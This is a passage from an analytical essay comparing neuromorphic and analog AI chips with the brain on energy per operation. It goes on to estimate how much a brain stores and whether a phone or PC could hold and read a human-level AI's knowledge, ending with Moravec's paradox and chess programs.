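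SpiNNaker 2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip has 152 small general-purpose processors that simulate neurons in software, plus circuits for common operations such as multiplying tables of numbers. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and 1.8 billion synaptic events a second. The chip is designed for systems of up to 10 million processors, or about 66,000 chips. On paper, such a system could process 1.2 × 10^14 synaptic events a second, slightly more than the higher estimate for the brain.

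It would need far more power, though. Each chip draws nearly a quarter of a watt before it does any work. Spread over 1.8 billion events a second, that alone is about 140 picojoules per event, or 700 times the brain's figure, and the work itself adds more. The same chip does ordinary 8-bit arithmetic at up to 2.7 trillion operations per joule, or as little as 0.37 picojoules each. Spiking uses much more energy per operation because the core has to handle a message, find the right synapses and update scattered totals, while dense arithmetic runs on a circuit built for it. A spiking network therefore has to skip many operations to save any energy.

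### Who wins depends on how busy the GPU is

The most useful results come from running the same task on a brain-inspired chip and a conventional one. The table gives the energy in millijoules.

| Task | Brain-inspired chip | Conventional chip | Brain-inspired chip used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising one gesture | SpiNNaker 2: 23 | Nvidia A100: 67 | 2.9 times less |
| The same, with six gestures at once (energy for each) | SpiNNaker 2: 23 | Nvidia A100: 11 | 2.1 times more |
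| Processing one training batch | SpiNNaker 2: 27 | RTX 4070: 89 | 3.2 times less |
| Removing noise from one frame of live speech | Loihi 2: 1.1 | Jetson Orin Nano: 37 | 32 times less |
| Removing noise from a stored 30-second clip (Jetson handling 256 at once) | Loihi 2: 186 | Jetson Orin Nano: 5.9 | 32 times more |
| Writing one token with a small language model | Loihi 2: 405 | Jetson Orin Nano: 723 | 1.8 times less |

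*Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) compared SpiNNaker 2 with the A100, a data-centre GPU, on gesture recognition. Both chips recognised 96.83 percent of the gestures. The A100 drew 61 watts whether it handled one gesture or six, so it used less energy per gesture when given more work. SpiNNaker 2 drew about 0.4 watts but took more than fifty times as long to process a single gesture.

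The training result has a similar weakness. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) reports 0.45 watts for SpiNNaker 2 and 13.5 watts for the RTX 4070, a gaming card that finished in one-ninth the time. The researchers took the GPU reading on a shared workstation, and they suggest a small embedded GPU would be a fairer comparison.

*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (Pierro, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compares the brain-inspired chip Loihi 2 with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, at removing background noise from speech. Its best-known figure is that Loihi 2 used 149 times less energy, but that counts only the time the chips spend computing. A frame of live speech arrives every 8 milliseconds, and Loihi 2 finishes each one in 0.076 milliseconds, then draws power while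 it waits for the next. Including the wait raises its energy per frame from 13 microjoules to 1,128.

That still leaves it 32 times better than a Jetson processing one frame at a time. Pierro and colleagues, most of whom work at Intel, also give a ratio of about 3 for a Jetson processing ten frames together. But ten frames of live speech take 80 milliseconds to arrive, and their calculation appears to allow only 8 milliseconds, so I trust the larger ratio more for a single conversation.

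The comparison favours Loihi 2 in two other ways. The Jetson used 32-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8 and 16 bits. The two networks were equally good until the researchers converted one to Loihi 2's integer arithmetic, which made it worse.

The rows with a single input matter most for a phone or gaming PC, which mostly serves one person. In these measurements, brain-inspired chips have an advantage of 2 to 32 times there, far below the thousands that people sometimes claim.

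The measurements also often leave out the energy used to load a network onto the chip and read the results back. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), these steps took 10 to 100 times as much energy on SpiNNaker 2 as the equivalent steps on a CPU or GPU. This extra energy is negligible when a chip runs the same network all day, but not when it keeps switching networks.

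*Constructive community race* (2025) describes a stricter method and follows many teams as they run the same model of a small patch of cortex on different machines. To test the original SpiNNaker, researchers measured power at the wall socket, which included the circuit boards, power supplies, network switch and cooling fans. They then divided the energy used by the number of synaptic events. If everyone measured chips this way, many of the published ratios would probably shrink.

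### Multiplying with voltages and adding with wires

An analog in-memory chip arranges its memory cells in a grid, with a wire along each row and each column. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. To multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights, the chip applies each input as a voltage to one row. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals its voltage times its conductance, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up in the column's wire.

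Suppose a column has two cells, with conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The cells produce currents of 0.2 and 0.6 microamps, and the wire carries their sum, 0.8 microamps. A grid of 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 of these multiplications in one step without moving any weights. Designers usually use at least two cells per weight so that they can represent negative weights, because a conductance can't be negative.

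Phase-change cells contain a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. Heat pulses set how much of the material is in each state, which gives the cell many levels of conductance. Resistive cells instead grow or dissolve a thin conducting thread.

An early phase-change network had 165,000 synapses. In 2023, *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* described a chip with 35 million phase-change cells. A speech-transcription network with 45 million weights ran across five of these chips with almost the same accuracy as in software. The chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, or about 0.08 picojoules per operation.

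IBM's 64-core phase-change chip, also from 2023, correctly labelled 92.8 percent of the small photographs in a standard ten-category test. It used 0.1 picojoules per operation in a fast mode and 0.4 in a more precise one. A resistive chip published in *Nature* in 2022 reached 85.7 percent on the same test. Its designers mainly compared its energy use with that of earlier resistive chips, so the comparison shows progress within the field but not an advantage over GPUs.

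These chips use less energy per operation than the brain's 0.2 picojoules per synaptic event, but that doesn't show they are more efficient overall. The chip figures are peak rates for one kind of arithmetic, while the brain's figure covers everything it does. The comparison is even less meaningful for smaller circuits. One digital in-memory circuit, which holds only one megabit, or about a short document, reportedly performs 444 trillion operations per joule. That is about 2 femtojoules per operation, a hundredth of the brain's figure.

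### Where the savings go

An analog chip multiplies and adds using voltages and currents in a grid of wires, but the rest of the chip works with digital numbers. Converting the inputs to voltages and the column currents back to numbers takes energy and space. A larger grid shares each conversion among more multiplications, but it also adds more currents together, so the converter has to read the total more precisely.

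A theoretical result suggests that this trade-off is fundamental. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the memory a digital computer needs for a problem corresponds to the precision with which an analog one must hold its values. An analog machine must still keep track of information, and it needs precision to do so. Several of the researchers work for anabrid, which builds analog computers, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

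**Noise and drift.** Two memory cells programmed to the same weight end up slightly different, and the glassy part of a phase-change cell keeps settling after programming, so the cell's conductance falls over time. Engineers often retrain a network with simulated errors so that it tolerates the real ones. This is practical for a small network but takes a lot of computation for a large language model. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) is part of a line of work that tries to avoid retraining.

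Smaller cells would fit more weights on a chip, but simply using less material can worsen a cell's analog behaviour, according to *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026). At extreme scales, the elements in the material can separate. The paper's design connects a second conducting layer alongside the material, which helps the chip read the cell accurately.

**Memory.** A chip can keep every weight beside the circuits that compute with it only if all the weights fit. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) presents a design based on the stacked flash memory used in phones. It holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, which is among the densest analog storage so far. At that density, storing one weight for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 21 square metres of silicon.

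Researchers developed today's AI on GPUs, and methods that suit GPUs have won partly for that reason. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) note in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that sparse and event-based methods would bring very little benefit on current AI hardware. This creates a vicious circle in which few people train large networks for brain-inspired chips because hardly anyone has them, and few people buy the chips because there are no good networks to run on them.

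A spiking chip saves energy only if most of the network is silent or missing, and removing connections reduces accuracy. When Pierro and colleagues removed 90 percent of the weights from one of their smaller networks, its sound quality fell by 7.3 percent. They recovered the quality by pruning a larger network instead, which still halved the arithmetic and cut memory by 36 percent. Those savings are useful but much smaller than 90 percent. Pruning also made the remaining neurons more active, which cancelled some of the benefit.

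### Language models on brain-inspired chips

By 2025, researchers were running language models on these chips. Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters for Loihi 2. Every weight is either zero or plus or minus a fixed value, so the chip can replace multiplication with addition. Running on 24 chips, the model generated 41.5 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, using 405 millijoules per token. A 400-million-parameter model on the Jetson generated about 14 tokens a second at 723 millijoules each.

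Abreu and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the comparison with the Jetson is not very fair. The Jetson ran a different model, trained on Italian text, using 16-bit numbers. The Loihi 2 measurement left out the layers that turn words into numbers and back, and the output layer would take seven more chips. The researchers had estimated 59 millijoules per token from a test on a single chip, but the full system used about seven times that.

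The model is also weak. It averaged 39.6 percent on six multiple-choice tests, where Qwen2, an ordinary model with 500 million parameters, averaged 51.1. On one test with two options per question, it scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Qwen2's better training, since an ordinary model trained the same way as theirs averaged only 41.1.

IBM's NorthPole has gone further by dropping spikes. It is a digital chip that does conventional low-precision arithmetic, and each of its 256 cores has memory beside it. The weights stay on the chip while it runs, so only inputs and outputs move on or off. In the original 2023 study, *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar 12-nanometre technology. The Next Platform, a trade publication, identifies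 that GPU as Nvidia's V100 and puts NorthPole's advantage over the newer H100 at only 5 times. I find the H100 comparison more useful to a buyer, but the V100 comparison is a better test of the design, because the H100 also benefits from a much more advanced manufacturing process.

NorthPole's drawback is its limited memory. Each chip has 800 square millimetres of silicon but stores only 224 megabytes, so large models need many chips. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) needed 16 chips for a model with 3 billion parameters and 84 for one with 8 billion. A model with 120 billion would take 440 chips in two racks.

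The system was very fast on the smaller model, though. Its 16 cards together generated 28,356 tokens a second for many users at once while drawing 672 watts, or 24 millijoules per token. The model used 4-bit numbers and was almost as accurate as at full precision. The 24 millijoules includes only the cards' energy use. A full rack of 18 such servers draws 30 kilowatts, so if each server uses an equal share, the total is about 59 millijoules per token.

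Outside the large laboratories, Chiel and colleagues name BrainChip and SpiNNcloud, whose chips descend from the SpiNNaker project, among the companies working on brain-inspired hardware. Nearly all the language-model results come from people at the company that made the chip, and independent teams have not yet repeated most of them.

### The distance to the brain

NorthPole running the 3-billion-parameter model is the best of these systems to compare with the brain, because the researchers measured its power during real work. Writing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 6 billion operations. At 28,356 tokens a second, the 16 cards do about 1.7 × 10^14 operations a second, close to the higher count of the brain's synaptic events each second.

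The chips use about 4 picojoules per operation, 20 times the brain's 0.2 picojoules per event. Including the rest of the server raises the figure to about 10 picojoules, or 50 times the brain's. If the brain has only 10^13 events a second, the low estimate, it uses about 2 picojoules per event, and the gap shrinks to between 2 and 5 times.

By the same count, Loihi 2 used more than 500 picojoules per operation on its language model. The rated speed of a NorthPole rack implies only 0.26 picojoules, which would make it almost as efficient as the brain, but the racks run language models far below that speed, so I'd ignore peak figures when comparing chips with brains.

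A factor of 20 is small in a debate where estimates of the brain's computing differ by a factor of 100 million. But it measures only energy per operation. NorthPole reached it with sixteen large chips serving many users, and the model it ran is far less capable than a person. A five-watt phone with NorthPole's efficiency could do about 1.3 × 10^12 operations a second. That is enough arithmetic if Byrnes's hundredfold saving is real, but about 1 percent of what the phone would need otherwise.

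## Could a phone or laptop hold what a brain stores?

A phone would also need enough storage for the system's knowledge. NorthPole needed sixteen chips for a model with only 3 billion parameters, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. But a person's knowledge may take up far less space than the synapses could hold. Estimates of what a brain stores range from about 125 megabytes, which would fit on any phone, to hundreds of terabytes, more than any home computer can hold. They differ mainly because some people count synapses and others count memories.

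### What the synapses could hold

How many bits a synapse holds depends on how finely the brain can set its strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) worked this out in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, using a three-dimensional reconstruction of part of a rat's hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The reconstructed piece measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 449 synapses.

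Researchers looked for places where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have carried the same spikes to the same neuron, so learning should have left them equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse. The researchers estimated strength by measuring the head of the dendritic spine, a tiny bulb on the receiving side whose size closely tracks the strength of the synapse.

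In 17 pairs, including some from two other animals, the typical variation was about 8 percent of the average size. The largest heads were 60 times the size of the smallest. At that precision, the range has room for about 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell from their neighbours 69 percent of the time. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, each synapse can store about 4.7 bits. For the whole brain:

10^14 synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 4.7 × 10^14 bits ≈ 59 terabytes

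That is nearly 5,000 times the working memory of a phone with 12 gigabytes.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the same rat tissue by another method and found 24 synapse sizes, give or take about five. Each synapse could store 4.59 bits if all sizes were equally common, but some are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits. In another part of the hippocampus, Samavat et al. (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, found only 10 sizes, or about 3 bits, even after the kind of stimulation that strengthens synapses during learning.

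At 3 bits per synapse, the total is still 38 terabytes. The number of synapses matters more, since Carlsmith's high figure of 10^15 would raise the total to 590 terabytes. The measurements of bits per synapse all come from small samples of rat hippocampus, and nobody knows whether synapses in the human cortex have as many distinct strengths.

Copying a brain would also require recording which neurons each synapse connects. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) describes a synapse by the neuron and the branch ending on each side of it, and optionally by its position and size. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, about eight times as many as storing the synapse's strength. A program could save space by grouping each neuron's outgoing connections, so that it stores only the receiving neuron for each synapse, but at 37 bits per synapse the list would still take about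 460 terabytes.

These figures describe how much a brain could store, not how much it actually stores. The brain also may not be able to retrieve everything its synapses could hold. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* (2014) points out that only an ideal observer, able to inspect every synapse directly, could use all the possible states. A brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes. According to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections* (2025), there was already a well-established theory of the information in a network's firing, but none for the information in its connections. The paper supplies one for a simple kind of memory network and finds that groups of synapses jointly hold information that can't be found in any one of them.

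### How much do people remember?

The other way to estimate the brain's contents is to study what people can remember. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's limit) combined estimates of how fast people form lasting memories with estimates of how fast they lose them. His answers were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which is one bit for every 100,000 synapses. He speculated that people recall things so flexibly because they have far more hardware than they need to store what they remember.

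Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reached a similar conclusion from the speed of human behaviour. A skilled typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. Other skills give similar results:

- Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it, and one record holder took about 5.5 seconds to do so. The cube has 2^65 arrangements, which makes about 12 bits a second.
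- A champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 5 bits a second.
- Another memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits a second.

The highest rates in their survey, for reading and for recognising objects, are 45 to 50.

Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at the pace of a champion card memoriser. The champion's actual rate of 18 bits a second would give about 7 gigabytes, again assuming no sleep. To the 4 gigabytes, Zheng and Meister add 0.8 for the genome, which assumes that every letter shapes the brain independently. The total of about 5 gigabytes is a ten-thousandth of the 50 terabytes they allow for the synapses.

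### What ten bits a second leaves out

The rate counts only the choices that affect a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. A brain could therefore take in and store much that the rate doesn't measure.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument nearly airtight for conscious tasks and memories. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that recording posture takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints recorded ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each.

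Storing 465 bits a second for 100 years would take about 180 gigabytes. But a knee is usually in nearly the same position as it was a tenth of a second ago, so most of those bits are repetition. People also don't remember where their joints were days ago. They retain the skill of walking, which takes much less storage than a record of every step.

A harder objection concerns what people learn from their senses without noticing. Zheng and Meister answer it with a well-known experiment in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world where edges point in a 40-degree range instead of all 180 degrees, a change worth only about 2 bits. This calculation works for edge angles, which are about the simplest thing a visual system can learn, but it is little help in estimating how much information it takes to learn to tell one face from thousands of others,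 or a friend's voice from a stranger's. Zheng and Meister concede that some unconscious route could carry more information, but they know of no convincing proposal for one.

Their calculation also ignores what people work out for themselves. The rules of chess fit on one page and in principle contain everything needed to play perfectly. But players who know only the rules lose because working out the best move takes too long, so players build up a store of patterns and judgements. A count of incoming information can miss some of this store, because players can derive it from what they already know. A brain may therefore hold more than it takes in so that it can think faster.

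### Byrnes's ten gigabytes

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated how much memory a human-level AI would need by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at full precision. He guessed that careful compression would reduce this to about 100 gigabytes, and that GPT-3 knew about 100 times as much as any one person about the things it covers, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. One person's knowledge of those things would then take up about 1 gigabyte. Brain scans and injuries suggest that roughly a tenth of the cortex deals with that kind of knowledge, so he multiplied by ten to get about 10 gigabytes.

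He checked the answer by calculating how fast a person would have to learn to fill that space. Filling ten gigabytes in 25 years would take 100 bits a second, which seemed to him, if anything, too high. That is ten times Zheng and Meister's rate. If he is right, the brain stores only a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

In June 2024, after a reader reminded him of memory savants, Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100, a figure he felt much more comfortable with. Kim Peek, the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, had supposedly memorised 9,000 or 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that this would take about 3 gigabytes, and perhaps much more, because Peek also learned phone books, which are harder to compress.

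Peek's books may need much less than 100 gigabytes. A book of 500,000 characters, at one bit per character, takes about 60 kilobytes, so 9,000 of them come to less than 0.6 gigabytes. Taking that in at 10 bits a second would require 14 years without a break, or about four years at the reading rates in Zheng and Meister's survey. That is an extraordinary amount of reading, but it is within the limits that apply to everyone else. The 100-gigabyte figure is best treated as a cautious upper estimate.

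The most common complaint about Byrnes's method is that it assumes what it is meant to show. One commenter pointed out that it treats a 2022 language model as already containing everything a person needs for human-level language, but how much capacity that takes is the hardest part of the problem. Cannell objected that GPT-3 can't know a hundred times as much as a person, because people are more capable.

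Byrnes replied that people's advantage over AI lies mainly in "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out", which he attributes to how brains learn and what drives them. He also asked what the extra hundreds of gigabytes could hold. If they held sights, sounds and movements, models already do a decent job of recognising speech, labelling images and controlling robots, he noted, and he believes each of these models would compress to less than a gigabyte.

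The commenter is right that the comparison with GPT-3 proves very little, because a model that does a decent job may lack exactly the knowledge that makes people better than it is. But Landauer's estimate and Zheng and Meister's did not rely on a language model, and both are lower than Byrnes's. The better reason to doubt these low estimates is that nobody can explain why evolution would build a store ten thousand times larger than its contents.

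### Why have so many synapses?

Part of the explanation may be that the brain stores many copies of the same information. To detect edges throughout a scene, a program can store one edge detector and apply it to each part of the picture, but each patch of visual cortex probably has to learn its own. The visual cortex is only about 18 percent of the whole cortex, and Byrnes has no equally clear explanation for the rest. He suspects the general reason is that synapses calculate as well as store. If a thousand different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses to hold it.

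Another reader suggested to Byrnes that the brain uses extra synapses to cope with noisy and dying neurons. Zheng and Meister doubt this, at least for neurons. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal with one-millisecond precision, and in the retina just one cell of each type covers each point of the visual field. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a blind patch, which suggests the brain keeps no spare copy there.

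Byrnes concluded in 2024 that learning needs spare storage capacity, which is the idea that matters most for a phone. He decided he had previously confused useful information with storage capacity. A model with 100 billion parameters, set at random and then trained on a single word, has enormous capacity but almost no useful knowledge. A brain might use most of its capacity to keep track of countless unlikely guesses about the world, in case evidence builds up for one of them. He thinks this is why AI researchers get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start, since they can discard the failed guesses after training.

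A finished system could then be far smaller than the one that learned. But Byrnes believes that an AGI must keep learning while it works, so it couldn't discard all of its guesses. He wrote that this let him explain a worry he already had about memory bandwidth. He didn't change his probabilities, because he thought the guesses probably matter for less than 1 percent of synaptic events.

### Does compression make thinking slower?

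Cannell accepts that the brain's true information content is probably much less than 100 terabytes, but he argues that this doesn't help anyone run a mind on a small computer, because a compact store takes more computation to use. In his example, a program can store a 3D scene as a small neural network, but it must then use every parameter to find the colour of a single point. It can also store the scene as a large tree of data, where searching a billion entries takes only about 30 steps. He compares the brain to the large, fast tree, and a language model that uses all its parameters for every word to the small, slow network.

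The brain's huge number of synapses doesn't seem to save it much arithmetic. If it did, a language model should need far more arithmetic per thought than the brain does. But in Byrnes's comparison with the language areas of the cortex, GPT-3 needed about a tenth as much, and even Cannell's figures put the two roughly level. Cannell proposed that the synapses instead help the brain learn faster, since the language areas manage with perhaps a hundredth of the training data. Byrnes came to a similar view a year later, so the two disagree less about why the synapses exist than about whether a system needs them once it is trained.

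Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* assumes that a finished system would have to hold a brain-sized network in memory. He says a single 2021 GPU has enough computing power to run such a network but less than a thousandth of the working memory it needs. Holding the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which together would have enough computing power to run 1,000 copies of it at once. A computer engineer who estimated that 17 H100 GPUs could do the brain's arithmetic also found that they had far too little memory. He allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections and found that even 48 of the cards would hold only about 5 percent of them. Holding all 68 terabytes would take 850 cards at 80 gigabytes each.

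A company with a million users could accept this, because running 1,000 copies on 1,000 GPUs averages one GPU per copy, but someone who wants to run one copy at home would have to buy all 1,000 GPUs.

### How much a parameter can hold

The size of model needed to hold a given amount of knowledge depends on how much each parameter stores. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the models had to learn. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter.

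At those rates, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would hold between 44 and 79 gigabytes, reasonably close to the 100 that Byrnes guessed. But if a person knows 10 gigabytes of incompressible facts, to use Byrnes's lower figure, a model would need between 22 and 40 billion parameters to learn them. Stored as 8-bit numbers, those parameters would take up 22 to 40 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold the model only near the low end of that range. For 100 gigabytes of facts, the model would take up 220 to 400 gigabytes. Byrnes based his figure on the size of a compressed model, so he may already have allowed for some of this extra space.

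Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes a model smaller. A model with 20 billion parameters takes 40 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit and 10 with 4-bit. Three-valued weights, like those of the language model on Loihi 2, take about 1.6 bits each, so 20 billion of them would fit in 4 gigabytes.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that converting a model's parameters to 8-bit numbers lost almost none of the knowledge it could store, while converting them to 4-bit lost more than half. So although 10 gigabytes can hold twice as many 4-bit parameters as 8-bit ones, it holds no more facts. No method can put 10 gigabytes of incompressible information into 4 gigabytes of weights. Skills may survive the conversion better than facts, since they often depend on rough patterns that tolerate some error. Cannell reports that learning takes about 5 to 8 bits per parameter and that running a finished model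 takes far fewer, which is another reason a device that only runs a system can be smaller than one that also trains it.

### Reading the memory fast enough

A device also has to read its memory while it computes. The table uses the RTX 4090's actual memory bandwidth and round numbers for a phone and a laptop.

| Device | Working memory | Bandwidth | Readings of 10 GB per second | Readings of 100 GB per second |
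|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 12 GB | 50 GB/s | 5 | 0.5 |
| Laptop | 32 GB | 100 GB/s | 10 | 1 |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,000 GB/s | 100 | 10 |

The last column is hypothetical, because 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in any of these memories. A PC could keep the rest in its ordinary memory, which is much slower than the graphics card's. Byrnes says that moving from 10 gigabytes to 100 makes little difference to his view, but only the smaller amount would fit on the card his estimate depends on.

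Nobody knows how many readings a second a mind needs. Byrnes thinks 100 is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. If a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, as he guesses, the phone could read 10 gigabytes one and a half times per thought, and the gaming PC 30 times. A language model reads all its parameters once for each token, so the phone could run a 10-gigabyte model at five tokens a second. That is about the speed of speech, which leaves no capacity for thinking before speaking.

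The brain uses each stored synaptic strength only when a spike arrives, once every one to ten seconds. But it has so many that reading them even at that rate could take the hundred RTX 4090s in Cannell's estimate.

Shrinking the brain's knowledge to 10 gigabytes doesn't remove this problem by itself. If the program still has to perform 10^14 operations a second, it must use each byte the card fetches about a hundred times. If a good program needs only a hundredth of the brain's operations, as Byrnes supposes, one use per byte is enough. A laptop would need a 1,000-fold reduction in bytes fetched per second, through reuse or better programming, and a phone would need a 2,000-fold reduction. Energy would be a smaller problem, since reading 50 gigabytes a second at 10 picojoules a byte takes only half a watt.

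The memory also has to hold what the system is currently thinking about. Byrnes expects this to take little space, because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons and a program could store a little about the recent activity of each. But even one byte per neuron would take 20 gigabytes, twice his original estimate for everything the brain knows. He again suggests reimplementing the computation rather than tracking each neuron. If a program kept one byte for each closely connected group of a hundred neurons, it would need only 0.2 gigabytes.

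### Keeping most of it in slow storage

Phones and PCs have much more storage than working memory. Storage keeps its contents when the power is off, but it is slower, at perhaps 5 gigabytes a second. At that speed, reading 10 gigabytes would take two seconds, and 100 gigabytes would take twenty. That is far too slow for a system that consults everything it knows at every step, but people don't seem to do that.

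Byrnes imagines Alice showing Bob a painting. It reminds him of nothing until she mentions a drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he sees the likeness at once. If Bob's brain checked every memory against the painting, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that most of what a brain stores is dormant at any moment, until a current thought happens to point to it. Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests the same, since people follow only one conversation at a party and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

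A program could copy this arrangement. It could divide 100 gigabytes of knowledge into 100,000 one-megabyte passages and summarize each as a list of 1,000 one-byte numbers. The summaries would take up only 100 megabytes. A phone could read them all in about 2 milliseconds to compare them with what the program is currently processing, then fetch the ten best matches from storage in another 2. Compressed text also takes less space than parameters to store the same knowledge, since an 8-bit parameter holds only 2 to 4 bits of facts.

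This works best for knowledge that comes in separate pieces, like names, dates and the contents of Kim Peek's phone books. It works less well for skills. Nearly every thought uses the ability to follow an argument, so the parameters for it have to stay in working memory. A system could keep separate networks for cooking and tax law and load whichever it needed, but swapping in 10 gigabytes would cause a two-second pause whenever the subject changed. And if Cannell is right that a mind needs the full brain-sized network, storage doesn't help, because a phone with a terabyte of storage would hold less than 2 percent of the 59 terabytes needed.

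Continued learning would also strain the storage. Suppose a gaming PC keeps its useful knowledge on the graphics card and its unlikely guesses in storage, and the guesses make up only 1 percent of the data it reads, the most that Byrnes expects. If the PC reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, 10 of those would have to come from storage, which is twice what the storage can deliver even when it reads long files from end to end. Checking thousands of unrelated guesses would require scattered reads, which are slower still.

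## How much of the brain does abstract reasoning need?

A human brain sees, hears, balances the body and guides the hands, but a machine doesn't have to do any of this to prove theorems or plan a company's budget. If reasoning uses only a small part of the brain, twenty watts is more than a machine that only reasons should need, and estimates of arithmetic and memory based on the whole brain are also too high. The best-known argument that reasoning uses so little of the brain comes from Moravec, the roboticist who estimated the brain's computing power from the retina.

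### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines need little computation for reasoning, which people find hard, and a great deal for seeing and moving, which people do without effort.

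Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, describes how groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well and as fast as college freshmen. But the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players when somebody typed in the moves. The only machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complex and unreliable.

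Moravec also roughly estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

His explanation is that animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very good at both. People overlook how well they see because everybody sees well. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is still clumsy at it. In the 1988 book he says that abstract thought "is not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it".

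Perception also involves far more data than reasoning. In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec notes that eyes and ears deal with megabytes of raw data a second, and that programs make sense of it by weighing thousands or millions of hypotheses. He says the idea that existing hardware is sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning" but is "preposterous for sensing". According to Zheng and Meister's survey, a person reading takes in about 50 useful bits a second, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of a megabyte.

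### A crow that does science

This suggests that a low-power AI could skip the most computationally demanding part of what the brain does. In 1991 Moravec wrote that AI had imitated some aspects of rational thought, but that this seemed to be "only about one millionth of the problem". If that were a share of the brain's computing, which he may not have meant, it would be 10^8 of the brain's 10^14 operations a second. By Moravec's own figures, a personal computer could do that in 1997.

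Chess is the strongest evidence that hard thinking can take so little computing power, though this took time to become clear. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that Deep Blue's specialised chips had about a thirtieth of the computing power of a human brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with about one-thirtieth efficiency, and took this as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power.

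Twelve years later, a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Argentina with nine and a half points out of ten. It ran on a phone with a 528-megahertz processor, which can carry out roughly 5 × 10^8 instructions a second. That is about a six-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed, and about half an instruction a second for each synapse in a honeybee's brain. So Christiano's remark that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's looks right, and Moravec's figure of a thirtieth reflects how Deep Blue's program worked more than how much computation chess requires.

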